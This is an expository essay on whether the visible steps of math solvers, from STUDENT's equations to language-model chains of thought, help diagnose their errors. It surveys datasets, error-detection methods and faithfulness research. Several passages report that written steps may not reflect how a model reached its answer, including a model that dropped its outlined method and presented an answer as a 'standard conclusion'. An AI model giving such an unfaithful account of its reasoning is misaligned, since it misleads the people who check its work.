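# Whether the visible steps of math solvers explain their errors

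## What does a math solver show besides its answer?

A math solver is a computer program that takes a mathematics problem and returns an answer or a proof. Researchers have built them since the 1960s. Many early solvers handled word problems, which pose a mathematics problem as a short text about a situation. Later ones also took on competition problems and formal proofs. Most solvers display something between the question and the answer, such as a list of quantities, an equation, a few lines of code, a paragraph of reasoning, or a proof. The term *intermediate structure* covers all of these.

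When a solver gives a wrong answer, an equation or a line of reasoning gives the people who build or use the solver something to examine beyond the number itself. How much they learn from it depends on what it contains and how the program produced it.

### One problem in five forms

In a school problem, 130 pupils travel in buses that hold 40 each, and the task is to find how many buses are needed. The answer is 4, since three buses carry only 120 pupils.

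Some solvers begin by extracting relations, that is, statements taken from the text of how two or more quantities are connected. For the buses, together with the two given numbers, the list might run:

- number of pupils = 130
- places per bus = 40
- total places = number of buses × places per bus
- total places ≥ number of pupils

Every quantity still has its name, so a reader can compare each line with the original sentence. The last line is not explicit in the text and comes from knowing that no pupil should be left behind. The list does not include a solution method or a requirement that the number of buses be whole.

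An equation such as 40*n* = 130 is much shorter, but it leaves out the names and has "equals" in place of "at least". Its solution, *n* = 3.25, is an implausible answer because the number of buses must be whole.

A three-line program restores the names and fixes the order of the operations:

```
pupils = 130
places_per_bus = 40
print(pupils / places_per_bus)
```

Anyone can run the code, or change the 40 to a 50 and run it again, but the code contains no reason for dividing. With 40, it prints 3.25 unless the programmer thought of the ten leftover pupils and rounded up in the last line.

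Written steps, which researchers also call a chain of thought, can include reasons: "Each bus holds 40 pupils. 130 ÷ 40 = 3.25. Three buses would leave 10 pupils behind, so the school needs a fourth. The answer is 4." This solution states the practical reason for rounding up. But ordinary prose has no fixed rules that a machine could use to check it, and a sentence can be vague or skip a step without anyone noticing.

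In the formal version, the problem is to find the least whole number *n* with 40*n* ≥ 130. A proof that the answer is 4 shows that 4 is enough, since 40 × 4 = 160, and that 3 is too few, since 40 × 3 = 120, so every smaller number fails too. A computer can check both parts, but this check does not cover whether the formal statement, which no longer mentions pupils or buses, matches the English one.

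A careless solver goes wrong at the rounding-up, and the forms differ in how they represent that step. The list of relations lacks it, and the equation rules it out. In the program it depends on one line, and in the written steps it takes a sentence. In the formal statement, the words "least whole number" settle it before any calculation starts. Someone looking for the mistake would therefore have to know where to look in each form, and that two of them don't include the step.

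### STUDENT and its equations

Bobrow's (1964) MIT doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, describes STUDENT, an early solver that displayed its equations. STUDENT accepted algebra story problems written in a restricted part of English and worked by matching patterns of words. Norvig (1991), in *Paradigms of AI Programming*, re-created the program and printed a short trace showing how it handles the input "If z is 3, what is twice z". One rule splits "if X, Y" into X and Y, another turns "X is Y" into an equation, and a third turns "twice X" into 2 × X. The result is two equations, z = 3 and what = 2 × z.

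Bobrow's own example is longer: If the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements he runs, and the number of advertisements he runs is 45, what is the number of customers Tom gets? STUDENT first made fixed substitutions, such as "2 times" for "twice". It then looked up each word in a dictionary and tagged those with a special function: "times", "square" and "percent" as operators, "gets" as a verb, "he" as a pronoun. Next it broke the text into three of what Bobrow called kernel sentences, simple statements with one relation each. It turned each into an equation by finding the operators in a fixed order of precedence, so that "20 percent" became 0.2 before the program dealt with "square". Any phrase without an operator became a variable named by its own words. This produced simultaneous equations: the unknown equals the customers, the advertisements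 equal 45, and the customers equal 2 × (0.2 × advertisements)². A separate routine solved them. STUDENT printed the answer, 162, and the user could also see the equations.

Because STUDENT named variables by their words, it treated phrases that differed at all, even "fathom" and "fathoms", as different quantities. A problem that was clear to a person could therefore produce equations with nothing to connect them. When that happened, STUDENT searched a store of general facts, tried treating phrases that looked alike as the same quantity, and printed what it had done. One problem gave the distance from Boston to New York as 250 miles and a car's consumption as 15 miles to the gallon, and asked how much gas a trip would use. The equations were not enough to solve it, so STUDENT retrieved the stored fact that distance equals gas consumption times gallons used. Under the heading "ASSUMING THAT",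 it listed three pairs of phrases it had treated as equal, including "distance" and the distance between Boston and New York. The answer was 16.66 gallons, and a user who doubted it could see the assumptions behind it.

When these measures failed too, the program prompted the user for more information. Given a ship's gross weight of 20,000 tons and net weight of 15,000 tons, STUDENT could not find the weight of the cargo, because nothing in its store linked the three. It printed its list of variables and asked whether the user knew any more relationships among them. The user typed that the cargo's weight is the difference between the other two, and STUDENT returned 5,000 tons. Its messages also distinguished two kinds of failure. It reported that the equations were insufficient for the ship problem. A problem about apples and oranges led to a quadratic equation, which its solving routine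 could not handle, and it reported that it was unable to solve the set of equations.

STUDENT could still misread a sentence that happened to fit a pattern. In Bobrow's example, the program took "times" in "the number of times I went to the movies" for multiplication and formed the product of "number of" and "I went to the movies". He also had to make the program answer in spans when asked how many spans equal one fathom. Without that restriction, he wrote, STUDENT would have replied that 1 fathom is 1 fathom, which satisfies the equations.

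### From templates to language models

Hand-written patterns covered few problems, and later researchers let programs learn from examples. *Towards Tractable Mathematical Reasoning* (Faldu, Sheth and colleagues, 2021) surveys the results. Statistical solvers took equation templates from solved problems, chose one for a new problem and filled its slots with the new numbers. MIT News described one of them, by Nate Kushman and colleagues, as translating natural language into a formal language such as arithmetic. Some of the neural networks that followed produced the answer directly, which left nothing to inspect. Others produced an expression tree, with the operations at the branching points and the numbers at the tips (for the buses, a division sign above 130 and 40), and a conventional program then calculated the value. Faldu and colleagues judged the trees easier to interpret than direct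 answers, though training such a network required problems already labelled with the right expressions.

Today's language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, can write any of the five forms on request, but by default they mostly write prose. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Any steps written before the answer are therefore part of the input from which the model produces the answer. *Position* (2026) describes this as two draws, first the steps from the distribution P(steps | problem), then the answer from P(answer | problem, steps). Because the second distribution also depends on the problem, the model may arrive at "4" by using the sentence about the ten leftover pupils,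 or directly from the question, with that sentence making no difference. STUDENT had no such direct route, because its solving routine received only equations.

Much of the evidence about written steps comes from two collections of problems, GSM8K and MATH. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) to help diagnose the failures of language models. It holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and a standard solution takes two to eight calculations, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), holds 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and is scored only on the final answer. GSM8K is no longer hard for language models; *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, scored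 96.8%. Researchers still use such problems because the correct solutions are known and short, so it is practical to check a wrong solution line by line.

### Diagnosing an error

Suppose a solver misreads the bus problem and writes: "Each bus holds 50 pupils. 130 ÷ 50 = 2.6. Rounding up, the answer is 3." Diagnosing this error involves three separate tasks. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, perhaps because three buses of 40 places cannot carry 130 pupils. Localisation is finding where the error is, in this case the first sentence. Explanation is saying why the error happened, and the text doesn't help with that because it doesn't show where the 50 came from.

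Locating an error requires a convention, because one mistake spoils the steps after it. The division and rounding above are correct as arithmetic, but they concern a bus that does not exist. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of error-finding, avoids disputes over such steps by asking only for the earliest wrong step, or for a verdict that there is none.

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave language models about 3,000 problems with worked solutions, roughly half of them faulty, and asked whether each solution was correct, which step first went wrong, and why. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, recognised 91.8% of the faulty solutions as faulty. It identified the first wrong step in 48.8% of them, and in 46.3% it also gave the right reason. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the scores themselves are of historical interest, but the gap between them shows that a model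 can often recognise a faulty solution without correctly locating or explaining the error.

In that test, the "reason" for an error is a mathematical explanation of the mistake. Human annotators wrote the reference answers by reading the solution and working out what was wrong with the first bad step and what the step should have been. These answers don't explain why this particular solver made the mistake. The written steps help explain that only if they reflect the process that produced the solver's answer. An intermediate structure that reflects this process is called *faithful*.

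The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who distinguish it from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. (An implausible *answer*, like 3.25 buses, is a separate matter.) An explanation can have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at spotting wrong outputs, although the highlighting doesn't reflect how the system reached them. So a structure can help people detect errors without being faithful, but explaining those errors requires more.

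Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality doesn't test its faithfulness. This matters most for wrong answers. A faithful record of a bad process will look bad, and a reader who prefers sensible-looking steps may prefer the ones that hide the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against simply accepting designers' claims that a system is inherently interpretable. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any readable account of a complicated process leaves something out.

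*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their definition and the idea of degrees, and adds that a proper check must be able to refute the explanation. For language models, every such check is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task and model.

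## Why should visible relations and equations make errors easier to diagnose?

To solve a word problem, a solver has to read the text, decide how the quantities are related (modelling) and calculate. If a program returns only a number, a wrong number could come from any of these stages. Visible relations and equations should let a person examine the stages separately.

The mathematician George Pólya divided problem solving into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Newman's Error Analysis, a method from mathematics education, uses a similar sequence to find where a pupil's work on a word problem goes wrong. *SMART* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied Pólya's division to language models. It turned 2,000 problems into separate tasks: picking out the key information, writing the problem in a formal language that a program can solve, doing the calculation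 without the story, and correcting a faulty solution. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both scored about 95% on picking out information. On the calculations, GPT-4.1 scored 45.7% and o4-mini 98.3%, and the gap in writing the formal version was smaller. These differences help to explain why GPT-4.1 got only 59.3% of the final answers right, against 93.8% for o4-mini.

Such scores describe a model's weaknesses over many problems. Finding out what went wrong in one solution requires looking at its intermediate structure. If its relations match the text and the answer is still wrong, the fault came later, in the calculation. If one of the relations doesn't match, that is the place to look. This reasoning assumes that each stage can fail on its own and pass its error on to the answer, as Qu and Gomes (2026) propose in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*.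 A relation also involves only a few quantities, so a reader can compare it with a sentence or two of the text without solving the whole problem.

Faldu and colleagues prefer expression trees to direct answers because networks that predict answers directly often learn shallow patterns in the wording. But they expect the trees to make up only "partly" for the opacity of neural networks. A tree shows the operations in a network's solution, but not how the network arrived at them. They suggest that explanations in ordinary language could make a network's reasoning even easier to follow.

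A relation-centric solver from 2022 was designed with tutoring systems in mind, because a pupil needs to see the steps as well as the answer. It extracts relations by matching patterns of keywords, parts of speech and punctuation. A neural network then adds relations that the text leaves unstated, such as the formula for the perimeter of a rectangle. The solver discards any relation unconnected to the unknown, replaces each named quantity with a variable and solves the resulting equations, keeping a record of its steps.

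The developers count a reading as successful only if the relations are enough to solve the problem without going back to the text. The calculating part receives only these relations, so any misreading that affects the answer must already be in them. A pupil can follow most of the record, but it doesn't explain why the neural network added the formula for a perimeter rather than, say, the one for an area.

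### Repairing one part

Proponents also expect visible structures to make errors easier to correct, since a person or program can replace the faulty part and keep the rest. Hong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Fixing*, automated this for expression trees. In one of their problems, a truck travels 100 kilometres in 2 hours, then continues at the same speed for another 3.5 hours, covering 275 kilometres in all. Suppose a network writes (100 ÷ 2) × (2 × 3.5), which equals 350. The repair procedure works backwards from the correct answer. The first bracket equals 50, so the second would have to equal 5.5 to give 275. Replacing the 2 or the 3.5 with another number from the problem doesn't achieve that, but changing the multiplication sign between them to a plus does. The procedure makes this change, and the network learns from the corrected tree.

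If the solver gave only the number 350, there would be no steps to work backwards through. But the procedure needs the correct answer in advance, so it can be used only in training. A change can also produce the right number by coincidence.

Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025), in *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, correct equations without knowing the problem's answer. A language model writes the equations, and a program checks them for warning signs that an expert has listed. If it finds one, a language model receives a description of the fault and revises the equations, and a conventional solver then calculates the answer. Yang and colleagues describe such equations as something people "can fully understand and verify". Some warning signs are rather coarse, however. One is that there are too many equations, and the accompanying advice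 is to reduce the number. This may well help the model, but it doesn't identify which equation is wrong.

### Four faults in the bus problem

The bus problem from the previous section is small enough to test the argument. Suppose a solver lists the relations for 130 pupils and 40 places per bus, and adds a line requiring a whole number of buses. It then solves 40*n* = 130 and rounds 3.25 up to 4. Each row of the table after the first introduces a single fault.

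| Fault | Relations | Equation and solution | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All correct | 40*n* = 130, *n* = 3.25 | 4 |
| 40 misread as 50 | Places per bus = 50 | 50*n* = 130, *n* = 2.6 | 3 |
| Division inverted | Number of buses = places per bus ÷ number of pupils | *n* = 40 ÷ 130 ≈ 0.31 | 1 |
| Slip in calculation | All correct | 40*n* = 130, *n* = 4.25 | 5 |
| Whole-number requirement missing | No false line | 40*n* = 130, *n* = 3.25 | 3.25 |

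The bare answers 3, 1 and 5 are all possible numbers of buses. Someone who multiplies them by 40 will notice that three buses are too few and five are more than the school needs, but can't tell from the numbers alone what caused the errors. An answer of 3 could just as well come from rounding 3.25 down.

The relations and equations are more useful here. The misread number is visible in both, because there is no 50 in the text. The inverted division is easiest to spot in the relations, because they name the quantities and the inverted line implies that a school with more pupils would need fewer buses. In the equation, a reader has to remember what 40 and 130 stand for. The calculation slip does not appear in the relations, but a reader can find it by putting the solution back into the equation, since 40 × 4.25 is 170, not 130.

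The missing requirement leaves no such mark. Every relation in the list is true, and the equation and its solution are the same as in the correct version. Only the answer shows the error, and a reader needs some knowledge of buses to notice it.

*AMIR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, lists error types that cover all four faults. The misread number would be a misinterpretation of the prompt, the inverted division a modelling error, and the slip a calculation error. The missing requirement would be a constraint error, which includes failing to enforce limits on feasible answers. The list is meant to ensure that "errors can be localized to where they arise". To find a missing line, though, the reader has to think of what should have been there as well as read the existing lines.

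### What the argument depends on

For a visible structure to help with diagnosis, three conditions have to hold:

- The fault appears in the structure.
- A reader or a program can find it there.
- The structure is what produced the answer.

Whether a fault is visible depends on what the structure can express. An early objection to equations is that they omit too much. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Using Intermediate Representations to Solve Math Word Problems*, give the example of three numbers with a sum of 15, where the largest is 4 times the smallest and the middle number is 5. The equations are *x* + *y* + *z* = 15, *x* = 4*z* and *y* = 5, and the solution is 8, 5 and 2. Nothing in the equations requires *y* to be the middle number. If the text gave the middle number as 12, the solution would be 2.4, 12 and 0.6, which satisfies the equations even though the "middle" number is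 now the largest.

Huang and colleagues therefore designed a richer language with 6 classes of object and 23 functions, including functions for "consecutive", "maximum" and the position of a number in a list. For "Find three consecutive integers with a sum of 267", the ordinary equation is *x* + (*x* + 1) + (*x* + 2) = 267. The new language has one expression for three consecutive numbers and another for three numbers with a sum of 267, so a reader can compare each with the text. An older language, Dolphin, had over 200 functions, but it followed the wording so closely that problems of the same type could have quite different representations.

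The new language was meant to make solvers more accurate. On number problems with linear equations, a neural network trained to write it got 50.8% right, while the same kind of network trained to write equations got 26.8%. On a more varied collection, the gain was small, from 13.1% to 13.9%. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether people could find errors more easily, but they had difficulty translating existing equations into the new language to create training examples, which suggests why equations can be hard to trace back to the text. One problem asks for 3 consecutive integers for which the first plus the third, multiplied by 3, makes 79. Its equation is 3 × (*x* + (*x* + 2)) = 79. The *x* + 2 could mean the third number or the largest one, and the 3 at the front could come from either 3 in the text. Of their linear number problems, 28.0% had an operation with more than one possible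 meaning, and 10.2% had a number with more than one possible source.

This example has the same gap as the bus problem. The equation's solution is about 12.17, so no three consecutive integers fit. The richer language wouldn't make this visible, because the full list of classes and functions that Huang and colleagues published has no way to require an unknown to be a whole number and no function for rounding up. The bus problem would become "the product of 40 and *m* is 130", and the solution would still be 3.25.

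One remedy is to give each requirement its own named entry. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tried this in a related field, with programs that let people explore "what if" questions. When a language model wrote the code for these programs directly, it most often mishandled the objective and the constraints, and code can run and look plausible without either. A specification language with named entries for both allowed targeted repairs, which raised the share of correct results from 52.42% to 80.42%. If a math solver had to fill in an entry for the kind of number required, a reader or program could notice when that entry was blank.

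Visible equations can also contain an error that a program has trouble finding. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, studied GSM8K solutions by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small and by now weak model. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which brings in $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true. Hegde's checking program also tested whether the solution used the given numbers, whether each step followed from known values and whether the solution reached the quantity asked for, but it did not flag this solution. A person comparing the first equation with the text would probably see no reason to multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten.

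Of the model's failed solutions, 67.1% contained no false equation. The checking program flagged 12% of the solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions. A stronger model would make a different mix of mistakes, but a wrong plan with correct arithmetic would still pass an arithmetic check.

Hegde also found that detecting an error often didn't lead to a correction. When the model tried again, with worked examples chosen for the way it had failed, it corrected only 12.3% of the wrong solutions. Most of the wrong solutions had no correct opening steps to keep, so the model essentially had to start over. Repairing one part, as in the truck problem, works only if the rest of the solution is sound.

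The remaining condition is that the structure produced the answer. STUDENT and the relation-centric program meet it by design, but a language model writing prose does not. *SymCode* (2025) describes a model that was asked to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular twelve-sided figure. The model outlined a counting method, then abandoned it and presented its answer as a "standard conclusion" from the literature on mathematics contests. Checking the outlined method would not reveal where the answer came from, because the model never carried it out.

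Asking a model for a more formal structure doesn't necessarily solve this. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the small model Llama 3.1 8B gave the right final answer to 45.2% of the problems, but wrote a formal version that led to the right answer for only 9.1%. Some of the difference may come from trouble with the notation, but the model must have solved most of the problems it got right without a working formal version. A developer who looked for the causes of its errors in the formal versions could therefore diagnose mistakes that didn't affect its answers.

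## What have equation-based solvers revealed about their own errors?

Some neural solvers write an expression and leave the arithmetic to a conventional program. The expression therefore produces the answer, which is one of the three conditions for using it to diagnose errors. These solvers are now mostly of historical interest, but their developers published individual errors, annotated problem sets and tests with altered text, which together show how much a person can learn about a mistake from the expression behind it.

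### Building an expression from pairs of quantities

Jie, Li and Lu (2022), in *Learning to Reason Deductively*, treated a word problem as a series of steps, each combining two quantities. Their solver starts with a list of the numbers in the text, plus constants such as 1 and π that a problem may require without mentioning them. A neural network scores every available operation, such as addition or division, on every pair in the list, and the solver carries out the one with the highest score. The result joins the list for use in later steps. The network also determines after each step whether to stop. If it continues, it first updates its internal representation of every quantity to account for the new result. Without this update, accuracy on Math23k, a Chinese collection of primary-school problems, fell from 85.1% to 77.8%.

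One example gives a division with a remainder of 8. The divisor is six times the quotient, and it is also 3 more than three times the remainder. The task is to find the dividend. In single steps, the solution is:

- 8 × 3 = 24
- 24 + 3 = 27, the divisor
- 27 ÷ 6 = 4.5, the quotient
- 27 × 4.5 = 121.5
- 121.5 + 8 = 129.5, the dividend

A solver that generates the whole expression as a tree starts with the final addition and has to produce 8 × 3 + 3 twice. Here its value, 27, is already on the list, and a reader can follow the steps in the order a person might take them. The reader may also notice that a division with a remainder should have a whole-number quotient, but the collection gives 129.5 as the correct answer.

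Jie and colleagues used the solver's steps to investigate an error. In the problem, an orchard has 255 apple trees, and "planting another 35 pear trees" would make the numbers of apple and pear trees equal. The task is to find the number of rows of pear trees, with 20 in each row. There are 255 − 35 = 220 pear trees, so the correct answer is 11. The solver began with 255 + 35 = 290 and answered 14.5.

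The half row suggests an error, and the first step shows where it is. That step uses only the numbers in the first two sentences, so Jie and colleagues looked for the cause there. The network had given the addition a probability of 0.068 and the subtraction 0.062. They rewrote the second sentence as "The number of pear trees is 35 fewer than the apple trees" and changed nothing else. The network then gave the subtraction 0.067 and the addition 0.061, and the solver chose correctly. They concluded that the original sentence had been hard for the network to interpret, which means the error came from reading the problem, not from the division by 20.

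The developers selected this single case, so it doesn't show how often their solver misread a sentence. More recently, *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) placed problems from the AIME, an American school competition, in stories and classified three language models' failures on them. Roughly 80% were formulation errors, in which the model translated the story into the wrong mathematics. These problems are much harder and the programs quite different, so the figure can't be applied to the orchard solver, but it suggests that reading remains a major source of error.

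Jie and colleagues measured one difficulty related to reading. In SVAMP, a test set of simple problems with deliberately varied wording, 44.5% of the problems contain a number that the solution doesn't need. Their solver got 27.0% of these right, compared with 63.6% of the others. A person can easily spot an irrelevant number in an expression, but it is harder to determine why the network selected it.

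### When the reference is wrong

Researchers check expressions automatically by comparing them with reference solutions, but the two can differ even when both are correct. In another problem from Jie and colleagues, two people type a manuscript at speeds in the ratio 5:3, and one types 1,400 words more than the other. The reference solution subtracts 3/8 from 5/8 and divides 1,400 by the result, 1/4. The solver calculated 5 − 3 = 2, then 1,400 ÷ 2 = 700, then 700 × 8. Both methods give a total of 5,600 words. When the researchers gave the problem to three people, two used the first method and one used the second. On Math23k, 85.1% of the solver's answers were right but only 79.0% of its expressions matched the reference, and at least some of the difference comes from valid alternatives like this.

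Reference solutions can also contain mistakes of their own. Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *MathQA*, published about 37,000 multiple-choice problems, each with an "operation program". Such a program is a sequence of operations from a list of 58. Each operation takes numbers from the problem, fixed constants or the results of earlier operations. Their own neural solver learned to write these programs. One problem asks how much fencing a rectangular field needs on three sides if the open side is 20 feet long and the area is 10 square feet. The solver wrote:

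```
divide(10, 20)
multiply(#0, const_2)
add(20, #1)
```

`#0` is the result of the first line, and `#1` is the result of the second. The field is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 feet wide, so the two short sides need 1 foot of fence, and the 20-foot third side brings the total to 21 feet.

Amini and colleagues wanted people to be able to relate every operation to the text or to an earlier step. People can do this for the fence problem but not for another that the solver got right, in which a 110-metre train crosses a 132-metre bridge at 72 kilometres per hour. The program adds the lengths, converts the speed and divides, which gives about 12.1 seconds. Its last line then rounds this down to 12, though nothing in the problem calls for rounding. Because the solver picked the answer option closest to its result, it could still answer correctly after an unnecessary step.

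Crowd workers created the reference programs by choosing operations and numbers from menus. The annotation platform accepted a program only if its result was very close to the correct answer. Amini and colleagues also tried showing workers the answer or a written explanation, but found that most then built a program to fit what they were shown, without reading the problem. So even a person can produce a sequence of operations that explains little about how the problem works.

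Three validators examined each MathQA program, and experts who checked 500 of them judged 92% valid. Later researchers ran the programs and found many more faults. Miao, Liang and Su (2021), in *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*, found that 27% of the programs for arithmetic-only problems did not give the labelled answer. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Calc-X and Calcformers*, allowed results to differ from the labelled answer by 5% and still had to discard around 30% of the collection. They noted that this contradicted a guarantee on the dataset's website.

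Some of these errors may come from how the collection grew. When the texts of two similar problems differed by no more than four words, Amini and colleagues copied the program from one to the other and changed the numbers. Such a small difference can still turn "more" into "fewer" or change which quantity the problem asks for.

A computer could find the mismatches by running the programs, which is an advantage of programs over bare answers, but a person had to explain them. Miao and colleagues read 30 of the inconsistent problems and traced 67% to a wrong formula, 23% to an incomplete or otherwise faulty text, and 10% to a wrong or unsuitable answer. Running the programs also can't reveal when one reaches the right number by a wrong method.

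Amini and colleagues also examined 50 of their solver's errors. They attributed 45% to "hard problems" that required long chains of reasoning, which describes the problems more than it explains the mistakes. Another 25% came from missing operations. For instance, the solver could not count the factors of 25 because its list had no operation for factorising. In 17.5% of cases, the problem text was wrong or insufficient. The remaining 12.5% arose when the solver assigned each problem to a subject by its typical words, before writing any operation, so a person who looked only at the resulting program would miss the cause. For example, the solver placed a question about the thickness of a cistern's bottom under physics instead of geometry because the text mentioned litres, metres and centimetres.

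### The formulas behind an equation

Even a correct expression can be hard to interpret. Suppose four trees stand along a 30-metre road, one at each end, and a pupil has to find the distance between neighbours. The expression is 30 ÷ (4 − 1), and the pupil may well wonder where the 1 comes from. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *LogicSolver*, attached a formula to each operation to answer such questions. In the formula for the subtraction, the number of gaps equals the number of points, including both ends, minus 1. Their collection, InterMWP, has 11,495 problems annotated with 210 formulas of this kind.

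The collection also lets researchers separate right answers from right expressions. Annotators listed as many correct expressions as they could for the 1,000 test problems. Yang, Qin and colleagues then measured whether the answer was right, whether the expression was on the list ("formula accuracy"), and whether the formulas attached to the expression were also right ("logic accuracy"). Despite the names, logic accuracy is the measure that concerns the 210 formulas.

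| Solver | Right answer | Right expression | Right expression and formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-EN, an older network | 63.9% | 60.2% | 43.2% |
| GTS with BERT, a stronger network | 80.3% | 76.8% | 66.5% |
| LogicSolver | 82.4% | 79.7% | 76.0% |

LogicSolver answered 824 test problems correctly, but 27 of those answers came from an expression that was not on the annotators' list of valid expressions. A few of the 27 may be valid expressions that the annotators overlooked.

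Others could resemble an example from Yang, Qin and colleagues. A rope 2 decimetres long goes exactly twice around a table, so the table's perimeter is 2 ÷ 2 = 1 decimetre. A solver can get this right by dividing the length by the number of turns, or by dividing it by a constant 2 unrelated to the text. Both solutions are written as 2 ÷ 2, so the equation alone would not reveal the fault, but the constant would give the wrong answer if the rope went around three times. InterMWP distinguishes the two solutions by recording which number in the text each part of the expression refers to.

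LogicSolver first retrieves three formulas that seem relevant and adds them to the problem text. A network then writes the expression. After the expression is complete, a separate module labels each operation with a formula, based on the text and the network's internal representation of that operation. These labels therefore have no effect on the expression.

Yang, Qin and colleagues also measured the labels for the older solvers, which had not received any formulas. For GTS with BERT, about 87% of the right expressions also had the right formulas. Evidently, an expression can be paired with a suitable formula even if the network produced the expression without it. The formula may help a pupil understand the solution, but it isn't evidence that the solver applied it.

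The retrieved formulas are a better candidate, because the network receives them before it writes anything, but their content seems to have mattered only a little. GTS with BERT, which has the same underlying network but no formulas, got 80.3% of the answers right. Adding three random formulas raised this to 81.5%, and adding three relevant ones raised it to 82.4%. With 1,000 test problems, differences of about one point could partly be chance.

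### Detecting and correcting equations in 2025

EDCIM, the 2025 method of Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind LogicSolver), uses visible equations to decide which solutions need another attempt. The equations come from Phi-3 Mini, a small language model that can run on local hardware. Its instructions include worked examples of seven types of problem, among them ages, mixtures and speeds, and tell it to return only equations. A problem about two siblings might produce:

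```
age_sarah = 2*age_brother
age_sarah + age_brother = 27
```

A conventional program, SymPy, then finds that Sarah is 18 and her brother is 9. Phi-3 tries every problem ten times so that the error detector can compare the attempts.

The detector checks whether the equations have a solution and looks for two kinds of warning signs. Some measure complexity, such as the number of equations, the number of multiplications or the depth of nesting, and others measure how much the ten attempts disagree. Each warning sign covers a numerical range, such as eight or nine equations. Yang and colleagues listed candidates, and a learning procedure chose among them using the correct answers for a tenth of the data. The procedure repeatedly adds the warning sign that catches the most errors, within a limit on false alarms. Users can raise that limit to catch more errors, but the detector then sends more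 correct solutions for revision.

If the detector finds a problem, a stronger model such as GPT-4o receives the original text, the equations and feedback. The feedback begins with the statement that the equations "have been extracted incorrectly", followed by a prepared description and matching advice for each warning sign, and then a worked example of a correction. None of the warning signs involves comparing an equation with the problem text, so the feedback can't identify errors such as reading 40 as 50 or adding instead of subtracting.

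Yang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K and on DRAW-1K, a collection of 1,000 algebra problems.

| Method | DRAW-1K accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | Share of problems sent to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 75.2% | 52.2% | None |
| EDCIM (Phi-3, then GPT-4o) | 85.7% | 74.4% | 36% and 43% |
| CRITIC (GPT-4o revises every solution) | 91.4% | 83.8% | All |
| GPT-4o alone | 91.6% | 84.4% | All |

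EDCIM corrected many of Phi-3's errors, but giving every problem to GPT-4o was more accurate. EDCIM costs less because it calls GPT-4o for only about two problems in five, and the ten Phi-3 runs it needs for each problem incur no fee on local hardware. These models are now old and their prices are out of date, but the same trade-off could arise with newer ones.

The warning signs were only moderately reliable. In one run on DRAW-1K, 31.2% of the flagged solutions were already correct. GPT-4o corrected 75.7% of the wrong ones but made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. A simpler detector, which checked only whether the equations had a solution, did slightly better on DRAW-1K, with 86.1% accuracy while sending 13% of the problems to GPT-4o. On GSM8K, however, the simpler detector led to only 69.5% accuracy, so the learned warning signs did help there.

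It is also unclear how much the feedback helped. When Yang and colleagues removed everything specific to the solution and kept only the worked example, accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points on DRAW-1K and 1.2 on GSM8K. Removing only the worked example lowered it by 3.9 and 4.1 points. Much of the improvement probably came from having a stronger model try again. When Phi-3 corrected its own equations, it reached 78.8% on DRAW-1K, compared with 81.9% from taking the most common answer among its solvable attempts. On GSM8K, self-correction did better, with 66.2% compared with 61.7%.

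Yang and colleagues observe that the warning signs reflect how difficult a question is. Long, deeply nested equations tend to belong to hard problems, on which solvers make more mistakes. Such equations can help decide where to spend money on a second attempt, but they don't explain what went wrong in the first.

### Right equations without the question

If a solver's expression reflects an understanding of the problem, the solver should usually be unable to write the correct expression when the question is deleted. Suppose Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The expression is 8 − 3 if the question is how many pens Jack has now, and 5 + 3 if it is how many Mary has. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) trained three neural solvers on complete problems and then tested them on problems with the question removed.

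With the question removed, the best solver still got 77.7% right on MAWPS, a collection of 2,373 elementary problems, compared with 88.7% with the question included. On ASDiv-A, the arithmetic part of the collection by Miao and colleagues, it got 64.4% without the question and 82.2% with it. Always choosing the most common type of expression yields only about 20%, so guessing can't account for these scores. The results don't show that the solvers always ignored the question, since they did better with it and some missing questions are easy to infer from the story. But in most cases they could produce a correct expression without being told what to calculate.

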